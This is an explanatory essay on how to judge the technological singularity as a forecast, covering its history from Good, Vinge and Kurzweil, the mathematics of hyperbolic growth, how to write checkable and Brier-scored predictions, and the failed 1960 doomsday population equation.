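# The Technological Singularity as a Prediction: How to Judge Whether It Is Plausible and Useful

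## What the singularity prediction says and where it came from

The technological singularity is a predicted transition in which technological change becomes too fast for people to foresee or steer what follows. In most versions, the cause is artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems would do part or all of the work of building more capable AI systems, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and each generation should then arrive sooner than the one before. The idea goes back at least to the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it its present name in the 1980s, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil made it famous with books in which he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045.

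According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on the risks of AI, people have used the word "singularity" inconsistently, and researchers who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) no longer use it much. The heads of AI companies still do. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Elon Musk as saying in February 2025, "We are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying four months later, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing comes back. Whether either man was right depends a good deal on what he meant, and the history of the idea explains why that is hard to say.

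### From Henry Adams to Ray Kurzweil

The American historian Henry Adams had much of the idea before the term existed. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe how in 1904 he generalized the doubling rate of coal extraction into a "Law of Acceleration", which he later extended to human thought. He expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

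The term "singularity" comes from Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann*, one of the founders of modern computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which he wrote made humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity" after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers have relied heavily on this sentence, though it gives no date or mechanism and doesn't mention thinking machines. The wording is also Ulam's, not a quotation from von Neumann. A page later, Ulam assessed his friend as a forecaster. Von Neumann had predicted the politics before the Second World War and the military events during it amazingly well, but almost as soon as the war ended, he wrongly thought another calamity was extremely likely.

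Alan Turing said in 1951 that thinking machines would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), the statistician I. J. Good described an explosion of machine intelligence in 1959. The version usually cited, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), explains how this would happen. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

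This argument is conditional. Good separately guessed that someone would, more likely than not, build the machine within the twentieth century. His definition doesn't specify how quickly the better machines would come. He also declined to predict what principles later machines would use, since other machines would design them: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vinge made that last thought central to the idea. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints his account of first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He followed it with a short piece in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, where he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". The Long Now Foundation, which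 hosted a talk by Vinge, quotes Stephen Hawking on the singularity inside a black hole as the place where the laws of science and our ability to predict both break down. Vinge also worried as a novelist. He complained that to set a story more than a century ahead, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Ten years later, Vinge developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium. The paper opened with the claim that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly after. Vinge described four ways such intelligence could arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.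 He based the date largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising this for thirty years already, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge argued by analogy that change would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, because every experiment has to play out in the world. Humans can run experiments in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran them faster still would make a comparable jump, and could spend part of its effort on building its own successor "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge distinguished this prediction from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress. He considered superhuman intelligence essential, and thought that without it there would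 only be a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. He also thought no government could stop progress toward superhuman intelligence, because each step brought such a large economic and military advantage that a ban would only hand the lead to someone else.

Kurzweil supported the idea with charts. Fisher and Severini describe him as a decorated inventor who holds the title of "AI Visionary" at Google, and they summarize the core of his theory, the "Law of Accelerating Returns". In this account, any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, forming an S-shaped curve. As it flattens, a successor takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, and the successive S-curves add up to exponential growth with no plateau. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) extrapolated this growth to predict machines that pass the Turing test (holding a conversation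 that a judge cannot tell from a human's) in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He calculated that the machine intelligence created in 2045 alone would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he wrote. He expected people to merge with the machines. He repeated both dates in a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*.

### Three claims under one name

Fisher and Severini, following a 2013 survey by Anders Sandberg, count nine overlapping theories of the singularity. Most of the disagreement is about three claims, which Eliezer Yudkowsky separated in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned about advanced AI. He gave each claim a modest core and a strong form.

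Accelerating change is the claim that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. In the strong form, associated with Kurzweil, change follows smooth curves that forecasters can use to predict roughly when a given technology will arrive. Accelerating change does not require a superhuman mind. Human engineers could keep chips and gene sequencing on their curves for another century without any machine designing its successor, and anyone with the charts would foresee most of the change.

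The intelligence explosion is Good's claim. Yudkowsky's strong form compares it to a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement in intelligence leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, and the process produces minds far beyond human level before it reaches a physical limit. If the average falls below one, the reaction dies out. An explosion doesn't require an accelerating background trend. It could follow decades of flat productivity, once a single research group's system became able to do the group's own job. Some outcomes of an explosion would also remain predictable, just as a spectator who can't predict a chess program's next move can still say with some confidence that it will win.

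Vinge's claim about foresight is that there is a prediction horizon, a point in time beyond which present knowledge allows no useful forecast. The strong form says that to know what a superhuman intelligence would do, you would have to be that intelligent yourself, just as you would have to play at the level of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it will move. If Vinge's reasoning holds, one mind well above ours would be enough to create this horizon, even if it came out of a slow biological programme, its arrival fit no particular curve, and it never built a successor.

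So any one of the three can be true while the other two are false. Yudkowsky also argued that their modest forms support one another, while their strong forms tend to conflict. For example, someone who makes a prediction for 2099 by extending the trend in computer chips past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI is predicting what those smarter minds will do, which Vinge thought nobody could. That person also assumes that progress will keep its old pace after much faster minds take it over, which contradicts the strong explosion claim. Kurzweil does roughly this when he describes intelligence spreading out from Earth after 2045 and saturating the universe.

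Vinge's 1993 essay makes all three claims within a few paragraphs. He based his date on the hardware trend, expected rapid change because machines would design machines, and described the outcome as unpredictable, writing that "our models must be discarded." The essay is powerful, but accepting the hardware trend gives a reader no reason to accept the other two claims.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

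"Accelerating" also covers more than one kind of curve, and the difference decides whether a date can come out of the mathematics at all.

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time because the amount added each year is proportional to the amount already there. Its equation is dW/dt = kW, where W is whatever is growing and k is a constant. Money at compound interest grows this way. Hyperbolic growth has a doubling time that keeps shrinking, because the amount added each year rises faster than in proportion to W. Its equation is dW/dt = kWᵃ, with a greater than 1. If a = 2, doubling W quadruples the amount added each year, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. In the table, both curves start at 1 and take two years to double for the first time.

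| Size reached | Exponential: length of this doubling | Exponential: years since start | Hyperbolic: length of this doubling | Hyperbolic: years since start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 | 2 years | 2 |
| 4 | 2 years | 4 | 1 year | 3 |
| 8 | 2 years | 6 | 0.5 years | 3.5 |
| 16 | 2 years | 8 | 0.25 years | 3.75 |
| 1,024 | 2 years | 20 | about 34 hours | 3.996 |
| 1,048,576 | 2 years | 40 | about 2 minutes | 3.999996 |

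The exponential column can continue forever, eventually passing any given size but remaining finite at every date. In the hyperbolic column, the doubling times (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + ... years) add up to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit inside four years. The formula for this curve is W = 4/(4 − t), with t in years, and at t = 4 it divides by zero. Mathematicians call that a finite-time singularity. This property of the curve is different from the transition that Vinge and Kurzweil predict. A very fast exponential could overwhelm human institutions without ever reaching infinity, and a hyperbolic curve fitted to old data may stop fitting new data.

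Shrinking doubling times do not guarantee a singularity at a definite date. If the first doubling takes two years and the nth takes 2/n years (2, 1, 0.67, 0.5, 0.4 and so on), the total time grows without limit, so there is no final date. Kurzweil's preferred curve is of this slower kind. In the mathematical appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he showed that any power law with an exponent above 1 leads to a singularity at a definite time, but he doubted this would happen because it was "hard to imagine infinite knowledge, given apparently finite resources of matter and energy". He thought the trends fitted a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially and W stays finite at every date. The book's first chapter also describes growth rates that are "still finite but so extreme" that they will seem to tear history in two, and its epilogue puts a ceiling of 10⁴²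 calculations per second on a one-kilogram computer, about ten thousand trillion times the power of all human brains together.

Kurzweil's date of 2045 is therefore a judgement about how much computing is enough to transform human life, not a year in which an equation reaches infinity. He also said that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage where an exponential trend becomes noticeable. An exponential curve has no fixed knee, because the year where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the vertical axis. Vinge wrote of an "exponential runaway", but successors that arrive at ever shorter intervals don't have the constant doubling time of exponential growth. Whether those intervals add up to a finite time, and so give a date, depends on how fast they shrink.

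### What a judge of the prediction has to check

To judge the prediction, we first need to know what the person making it would accept as its arrival or its failure. Vinge specified this better than most. He said that if he was wrong, hardware curves would begin to level off early in the new century because nobody could automate the growing complexity of chip design. There would be some very powerful machines, but nothing that ever "wakes up". Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, defined the singularity as a period of change so fast and far-reaching that human existence will be "irreversibly altered", a definition with no threshold. Later usage is looser still. In July 2026 Altman said that the singularity was under way, and that it was all part of one exponential with no decisive tipping point. By that description, accelerating change would be enough, even without Good's explosion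 or Vinge's horizon.

Each version of the prediction needs a different test. Testing accelerating change means naming the quantity that is growing, measuring whether its doubling time is constant or shrinking, and asking what would stop the growth. The intelligence explosion depends on whether each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next by enough to keep the process going without people. Klainerman doubts that anyone has shown this. He grants that present systems can improve parts of the machinery by which they learn, but he regards that as radically different from a process that sustains itself. If he is wrong, the evidence should appear in the pace of AI research and eventually in economic output. A prediction horizon is harder to test because it is a claim about what people cannot foresee. The closest test is how well people have forecast technology over ten or thirty years when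 no superhuman mind was involved. If those forecasts were poor, then difficulty predicting what 2050 will be like is not new.

The forecasters' track records also need checking. Adams, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil all gave dates or periods, several of which have passed.

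## Stating the prediction so that it can be checked

If a prediction of the singularity gives only a date, such as 2045, people can still disagree in 2045 about whether it happened. Forecasters who score their predictions therefore write down four things before anyone knows the outcome: an event, a date by which it will happen, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether the forecast came true.

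To be checkable, a prediction needs a date, a probability and a resolution criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether it came true. Without a date, the forecaster can always answer "not yet". The probability shows how confident the forecaster is, whereas a claim that something "might" happen can't be proved wrong. The criterion is easy to forget because "AI smarter than humans" seems like a complete description until two people have to agree on whether a particular program qualifies. A good criterion specifies what will be measured, who will measure it, and how the prediction will be judged if nobody does.

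The word "singularity" specifies none of the four. It works well enough as the name of a subject, but it is useless as a forecast until the person using it says what they would count as a singularity.

### What Altman and Musk left out

Altman opened *The Gentle Singularity* by claiming that we are past the event horizon, but he never explained what the horizon was. Fortune (2025) took it to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Klainerman took it to be autonomous self-improvement, which he doubts anyone has achieved. The rest of Altman's essay is closer to Klainerman's view than to its own opening claim. Altman conceded that using AI tools to help build better AI is different from a system rewriting its own code with no human involved, and he called the present arrangement "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit"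 along "one smooth curve", but he gave no way to tell where on that curve the horizon lies.

The metaphor also makes it easy to excuse missing evidence. A person falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing when crossing the horizon. Altman remarked that life past the horizon was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be", but we would expect that whether or not we had crossed it.

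Sam Altman said in July 2026 that the singularity was under way, and according to Fortune (2026), he was already looking past superintelligence to what comes after it. Riemer and Peter (2026) replied in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that he was wrong. Altman had not named a criterion for the singularity, so he and his critics had no agreed fact that could settle the dispute.

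The essay also makes some dated predictions, though people quote them less. Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can figure out novel insights. That has a date and a rough probability, so it is nearly a forecast, but whether it came true depends on what counts as a novel insight. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in October it released hundreds more AI-generated manuscripts. If a correct proof that had eluded mathematicians counts as an insight, and the proofs hold up, Altman was right. Klainerman accepts that many of the results may be correct but argues that the creative core of mathematics is inventing concepts, which he thinks AI has not shown it can do. By his standard the prediction could still fail. Altman also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that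 can do tasks in the real world. Robots have already welded cars for decades, and the word "may" means the prediction would not be false even if no such robots appeared.

Musk did supply a date, but not the event, the probability or the criterion, when he posted on X in January 2026 that we had entered the singularity and that "2026 is the year of Singularity", as an opinion piece in Fair Observer recounts. On a podcast that month, he explained that the singularity is "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon", at which AI surpasses human intelligence (LaPresse, 2026). Two weeks later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he projected that AI *could* surpass human intelligence as early as 2026, according to *Musk forecasts AI-driven economic boom, predicts machines may outthink humans by 2026* (Umeh, 2026). So within one month he described the same event as past and as possible.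 He was still announcing it in November, according to a news item reposted on a web forum in *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), which reports that he used the word on the same day for both a claimed safety improvement in Tesla's driving software and the arrival of superintelligence. A forum repost is weak evidence of what he wrote, but this loose usage matches his better-documented statements.

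Musk is sometimes more precise. On 31 August 2026 he predicted that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, which specifies an event and a date. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus (2026) compares this with Musk's April 2024 guess that AI would be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus says the 2024 prediction failed and doubts the newer one. He offered to bet Musk a million dollars on each and got no reply. To settle a bet, the two men would have had to agree on a resolution criterion.

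### Whether anyone can forecast the unforeseeable

An older complaint about the singularity is that the prediction is self-defeating. If nobody can foresee what comes afterwards, it is unclear what the person predicting it claims to know.

The complaint applies only to some predictions. Weather forecasters can say with great confidence that their day-by-day forecasts will be worthless a few weeks out. Similarly, a person can consistently predict that we will reach a point beyond which prediction fails. They contradict themselves only if they also predict abundance or extinction after that point. But even the consistent version needs an event that people can observe, and "things became unpredictable" is a poor one because ordinary technology surprises people too.

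In a 1995 *Wired* interview, now archived by Elon University, Vinge said of the singularity that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". This was his strongest wording, and it invited the complaint that the prediction can't be checked. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organized a debate, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, 13 did, and Vinge replied to them. Two weeks of open debate followed on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group enthusiastic about using technology to overcome human limits.

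Vinge had compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. Hanson thought this comparison assumed that no creature can understand one a few levels more intelligent. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they can't handle abstract ideas. Humans can, and they have general languages and a science of minds, so someone could explain to them at least the broad nature of a greater mind. He expected the future to get gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as it always has, with no point beyond which we can predict nothing. He also objected that the word "unknowable" discouraged people from thinking about life after the singularity, and that Vinge's admirers scolded those who tried. Vinge himself kept speculating about it, which suggested to Hanson that Vinge didn't fully believe it was unknowable.

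In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson's view of the mind, and that he had come to find it more plausible that a superhuman being would be much like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. He still had a hunch that the strong claim was true, but he defended only a milder one, that progress driven by superhuman intelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress. Hanson accepted this wording and turned to how fast the change would come. Ten days into the debate, he concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", with no claim about the date or the speed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

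I think most readers would agree that Hanson won the argument about knowability, but this made the prediction harder to test. One successful forecast could refute "completely unknowable", but "less understandable" has no scale to test it against. Vinge ranked his scenarios, with a very sudden takeoff first and no singularity second, but he gave no probabilities and called betting on them "really foolish now".

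Even in a world run by superhuman minds, people might get some simple facts about those minds right without following their thoughts. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, pointed out that insects predict humans fairly well by their own modest standards. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets, and lice and cockroaches have long prospered alongside us. But a butterfly's instincts don't protect it from insecticide, and the things a weaker mind fails to predict may be the ones that kill it.

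Physical limits are a firmer basis for prediction. Vinge said that he didn't expect even superhumans to compute effectively with infinite numbers, and we can expect a superhuman mind to travel slower than light without knowing what it wants. Incentives narrow the possibilities further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the commentators, argued that if many independent superintelligences were competing, ordinary economic reasoning would predict some of their behaviour. He suspected there might not be many, in which case this argument would help much less. He also thought their makers might be able to choose their values, so that knowing those values would help predict the outcome. He added that if the strong claim is right and nothing after the singularity can be known, nobody has any reason to try to make it go well, because no action now has foreseeable effects then.

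Conditional forecasts can be checked in parts. During the debate, Hanson predicted that output might double about every two years if computers came to dominate the economy and total computing power kept growing at its 1998 pace. A critic can deny that computers will dominate, or accept that they will and dispute the growth rate, without having to know what a superhuman mind would think. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) applies the same approach to history, estimating from past growth that the world economy might switch to a much faster mode of growth in about a century and a half.

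### Thresholds that forecasters now use

Forecasters have mostly stopped predicting "the singularity" and instead predict closely related events. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his AI newsletter, thezvi, that people who argue about timelines are often talking about different events, and he listed several. Four substitutes for the singularity matter most here.

A superhuman AI researcher is AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, uses this threshold because it marks the point where the loop in Good's argument could run without people. It's a good test of the mechanism, but outsiders can't perform it because it depends on what a company would prefer, and the company may have commercial reasons to exaggerate. Reaching the threshold also wouldn't guarantee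 fast progress, since even an excellent AI researcher has to wait for chips and for experiments to finish.

AI able to do all digital work is a broader threshold. The AI Futures Project calls it Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI that could automate all white-collar work, and its members gave a 35–65% chance of it before 2028. Musk's "anything digital" is about the same idea. The threshold has the generality that Vinge and Good had in mind, and anyone with access to a system can test whether it qualifies. But read literally, "all" excludes a system that outperforms experts at 990 jobs in a thousand, even though such a system would change the world. Some of the work, such as the Pulitzer-worthy novels that Marcus mentions, also needs a human to judge its quality. And because the threshold concerns what AI could do digitally, meeting it wouldn't show whether employers use AI or whether AI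 can do manual work.

Mowshowitz expects the first threshold to lead quickly to the second, because AI systems would do the research to build the better AI. That may be right, but it is the intelligence explosion argument, so a forecaster who treats the two thresholds as interchangeable assumes what is in dispute.

A sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress would be a direct measure of acceleration. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, two honest judges could disagree about whether the doubling has happened. A doubling also wouldn't show that AI caused the acceleration, because a company can speed up by buying more chips. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.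 Nor is one doubling enough to show a runaway, because if the pace then holds steady, the result is ordinary exponential growth with a shorter doubling time.

Explosive economic growth means world output growing many times faster than today, often set at 30% a year or more. At 30% the economy doubles in about 2.6 years, against 23 years at 3%. Statisticians already publish growth figures and no AI company controls them, so this measure is the hardest of the four to fake. It may also be the last to show a change. Finney thought laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, so technology could change beyond recognition while growth still looked normal. Hanson answered that people have always had more ideas than they could use, so he saw no reason here to stop using growth as the measure. Growth might also never register the change if AI killed everyone.

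Some events matter more than any of these but make bad thresholds. The clearest example is the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. It is the item on Mowshowitz's list closest to Altman's event horizon. When Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote that he was very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, one reader asked whether it might have lost control three months earlier. Nobody could point to an observation that would rule this out. However, the AI Futures Project assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown in its forecasts, which would be an odd assumption if a slowdown were already impossible.

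### Turning a slogan into a score

Altman also claimed in June 2025 that "the takeoff has started". This is too vague to check, but we can make it checkable with the third threshold. For example, we could ask whether AI progress at Anthropic will be at least twice as fast as its historical rate in each half of 2027. We would settle this using METR's central estimate for each half-year, with the same historical baseline as in 2026. If METR hasn't published both estimates by 30 June 2028, the question is void and nobody gets a score.

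This question is narrower than what Altman wrote. He never agreed to it, and a "no" wouldn't refute him if he meant something else. It also doesn't cover the cause of the speed-up, which would need a separate question. But two people who disagree about the takeoff can use it to compare the probabilities they each give to a "yes".

Suppose one forecast is 80% and the other 10%. The Brier rule, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, scores each forecast by the square of its error. For yes-or-no questions, the score is usually (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

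| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The squaring makes confident errors expensive. If we read Musk's flat "will" as 100%, he scores either 0 or 1.

The rule also rewards people for saying what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is b and states p, her expected score is (p − b)² + b(1 − b). The second term depends only on her belief, so she does best by stating p = b, which makes the first term zero. If she believes 30%, her expected score is 0.21 if she says so and 0.46 if she says 80% to get attention.

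A forecaster's score on one question is weak evidence of skill. If the true chance of an event is 10%, someone who forecasts 10% will still get a poor score of 0.81 one time in ten. It takes many questions to distinguish skill from luck, so it is hard to judge someone whose only prediction is a single transition in 2045. They can help by also forecasting what should happen in 2027 or 2030 if they are right.

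### When a warning doesn't need a date

Some warnings deserve attention even without a date. Engineers in earthquake zones strengthen buildings without knowing when an earthquake will come, because the buildings will stand for decades and strengthening them costs little compared with losing them. As a rough rule, a precaution is worth its cost when the chance of needing it while it lasts is greater than the cost divided by the loss it would prevent. A $1 million safeguard that would prevent a $50 million loss breaks even at a 2% chance. Someone with no idea whether superhuman AI will arrive in 2028 or 2045 might still be sure that the chance of needing the safeguard during its lifetime is above 2%.

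Other decisions depend on timing, and an undated warning is nearly useless for those. A student deciding whether to begin ten years of medical training needs to know whether the work will still be there when she finishes. Without a date, she can at best look for a plan that would work for several possible dates. Mowshowitz similarly advises that a plan is bad if it would fail if superintelligence arrived in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer.

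People can exploit this rule by describing the loss as infinite, because any probability above zero then justifies any precaution, forever. A warning without a date therefore needs a finite estimate of the harm, and signs that would make its author more or less worried over time. Vinge offered some in 1993, such as automation moving into higher and higher-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment. In 1998 he added that builders of the most powerful systems would turn from deterministic engineering toward biological methods, and that within ten or fifteen years those systems might best be described in animal terms. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has since compared making AI models to growing a biological organism. That seems to match Vinge's prediction, although it came later than he suggested and "best described" leaves a lot to judgment. Vinge also said that if large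 software projects kept failing because of their complexity, however much the hardware improved, he would take it as some evidence that the singularity was not coming.

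## Testing growth curves that point to a date

Some forecasters get their date by fitting a growth curve to past measurements and finding the year in which the curve reaches infinity. Such a date is easy to check. In the most famous example, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) calculated that the number of people on Earth would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has just passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people.

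The paper doesn't mention AI, but it is a very good test of the method because population counts are fairly reliable, it includes the full equation, and we now have 66 years of newer data to compare with its prediction.

### The doomsday equation

Heinz von Foerster worked on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control, at the University of Illinois. Biologists of his time usually assumed that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete for food, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and his two co-authors supposed that a larger human population might instead grow faster per person, because people communicate and form coalitions, and more of them might protect themselves better against hunger and other dangers.

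If N is the population, their assumption was:

growth per person = c × N^(1/m)

Here c and m are constants to estimate from the data. Multiplying by N gives the growth of the whole population, dN/dt = c × N^(1 + 1/m). The power of N is above 1, so the growth is hyperbolic, and the solution is:

N = K / (T − t)^m

In this formula, t is the year, K is another constant, and T is the year when the denominator reaches zero. The authors found 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and chose the values of T, K and m that made the curve fit them best. They got T = 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, with K = 179 billion and m = 0.99. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%.

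Because m is so close to 1, each doubling takes about half of the time left before T. (The paper prints 0.445 instead of a half, but its own formula gives 0.50.) In 1960, the time left was 2026.87 − 1960 = 66.87 years. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. The table compares the curve with rounded United Nations estimates.

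| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | just over 6 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | just under 8 billion | 14% |
| November 2025 | 179 billion | just over 8 billion | 99% |

The curve predicted world population well for about three decades. According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall found that it was more accurate than the standard projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. The historian Alan MacEachern, writing in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), says the curve began to fail in about 1993, when the real population started to fall below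 it.

The trend had broken long before that. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* (2026) puts the peak of world population growth at about 2.3% a year in 1963, only three years after the paper appeared. The growth rate then fell, but the curve required it to rise every year and pass 2.3% by 1984. In Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right." The break didn't show in the totals at first because the curve had started a little low and rapid growth in the 1960s kept the real population above it. Anyone who compared growth rates would have known by 1984 at the latest, about nine years before the totals crossed.

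Growth slowed because people had fewer children. Contraception became easier to get, more women went to school and took jobs, and families moved to cities. Von Foerster and colleagues had proposed halving the birth rate to hold the population steady, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children as one idea under discussion. The world's birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half. Some governments used force, including India in the 1970s and China with its one-child policy, but *Doomsday Friday* (Pielke, 2026) attributes the change mainly to families' own choices. Death rates fell as well, so the population is still growing. The UN expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

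### What the error of 5.5 years left out

The forecast was made 66 years ahead with an uncertainty of only 5.5 years. That figure measured how much the date could move given the scatter in the historical estimates, assuming that the equation was right and would stay right. It did not include any chance that people would change how many children they had. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) reports that the demographer Peter McDonald thinks fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead.

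Even without a change in behaviour, the date depends on how closely one keeps to the best-fitting constants. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page with an interactive version of the model, invites readers to move the end date to 2100 and raise the exponent to 1.17, and the fit still looks reasonable by eye. The date also depends on the starting point. Birchenall points out that someone in 200 BCE who extended the trend since the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000. As a joke, he also applied Japan's present decline to the whole planet and got an empty Earth on 5 May 3108.

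The authors thought their forecast was safe because it extrapolated "only 4 percent" beyond their last data point. That figure is correct for years since the time of Christ, but the forecast also extrapolated the population from about 3 billion to infinity. The curve became biologically impossible near the end, because by May 2025 the population would have had to double in nine months, the length of one pregnancy.

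It is unclear how seriously von Foerster took the date. The thirteenth of November was his birthday, and in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) recalls discussing the paper with him. Rocha says that von Foerster wanted to mock models that assume nothing will change, and to persuade people to curb population growth before the planet's limits stopped it. However, when mathematicians and demographers attacked the paper in letters to *Science*, von Foerster and his co-authors vigorously defended the mathematics. Textbooks cited the equation at face value into the 1980s.

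The paper's subtitle gave the date only for a population that kept growing as it had for two thousand years. That claim is still true, even though the trend ended. Pielke reads it as a demonstration that the trend could not last another century.

### Why the curve fitted for so long

The early data points are guesses, since nobody took a census of the world in the year 1. Even so, a curve is unlikely to follow population through so many centuries by accident. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer explained the old pattern as a feedback loop in which more people come up with more inventions, and better technology allows the world to support more people.

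A simple version of this loop leads almost exactly to von Foerster's equation. Suppose people have as many children as they can feed, so that population is proportional to the level of technology, and each person has the same small chance each year of making a discovery that raises that level by, say, a millionth of a percent. Twice as many people then make twice as many discoveries, so technology and population both grow at twice the percentage rate. Growth per person is therefore proportional to the population, N. This is von Foerster's assumption with m = 1, and he estimated m from the data as 0.99.

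The blogger Scott Alexander (2019) argues in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* that the loop broke around the time the paper came out. By Alexander's account, the world's population hardly grew between 2000 and 1000 BC but doubled in the fifty years before 1960. After that, technology kept improving, but richer families had fewer children, so the number of potential inventors stopped rising in step with what the world could feed. The first assumption in the simple version no longer held.

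Alexander suggests that AI could restart the loop, since money might then buy researchers directly. That may be right, but the two thousand years of population data can't support it, because they record a different mechanism, a loop that depended on births.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Population can be counted in people, but Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns covers technology as a whole, which has no obvious unit. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended the law back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang. His best-known evidence is a chart of milestones, including the origin of life, the first humans, the invention of writing and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how much time passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the time by ten. The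 points fall close to a straight line that slopes down toward the present, which seems to show that big changes have been arriving faster and faster for billions of years.

But people choose the milestones, and they know more about recent events and divide them more finely. A list made this way will show acceleration even if the real pace of change was constant. The telephone and the personal computer each get a point, though they came within about a century of each other, while hundreds of thousands of years of improving stone tools might get one or two. A specialist in stone tools could easily list a dozen milestones for that period.

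The axes then turn almost any such list into a line. Suppose we pick one event from 1,000,000 years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, and so on down to 10 years ago. The gaps between neighbouring events are 900,000 years, 90,000, 9,000, 900 and 90, which form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. It doesn't matter which events we choose, as long as we take one from each period. Someone in 1500 who followed the same rule, counting back from that year, would have drawn the same line, and it would have run down to 1500.

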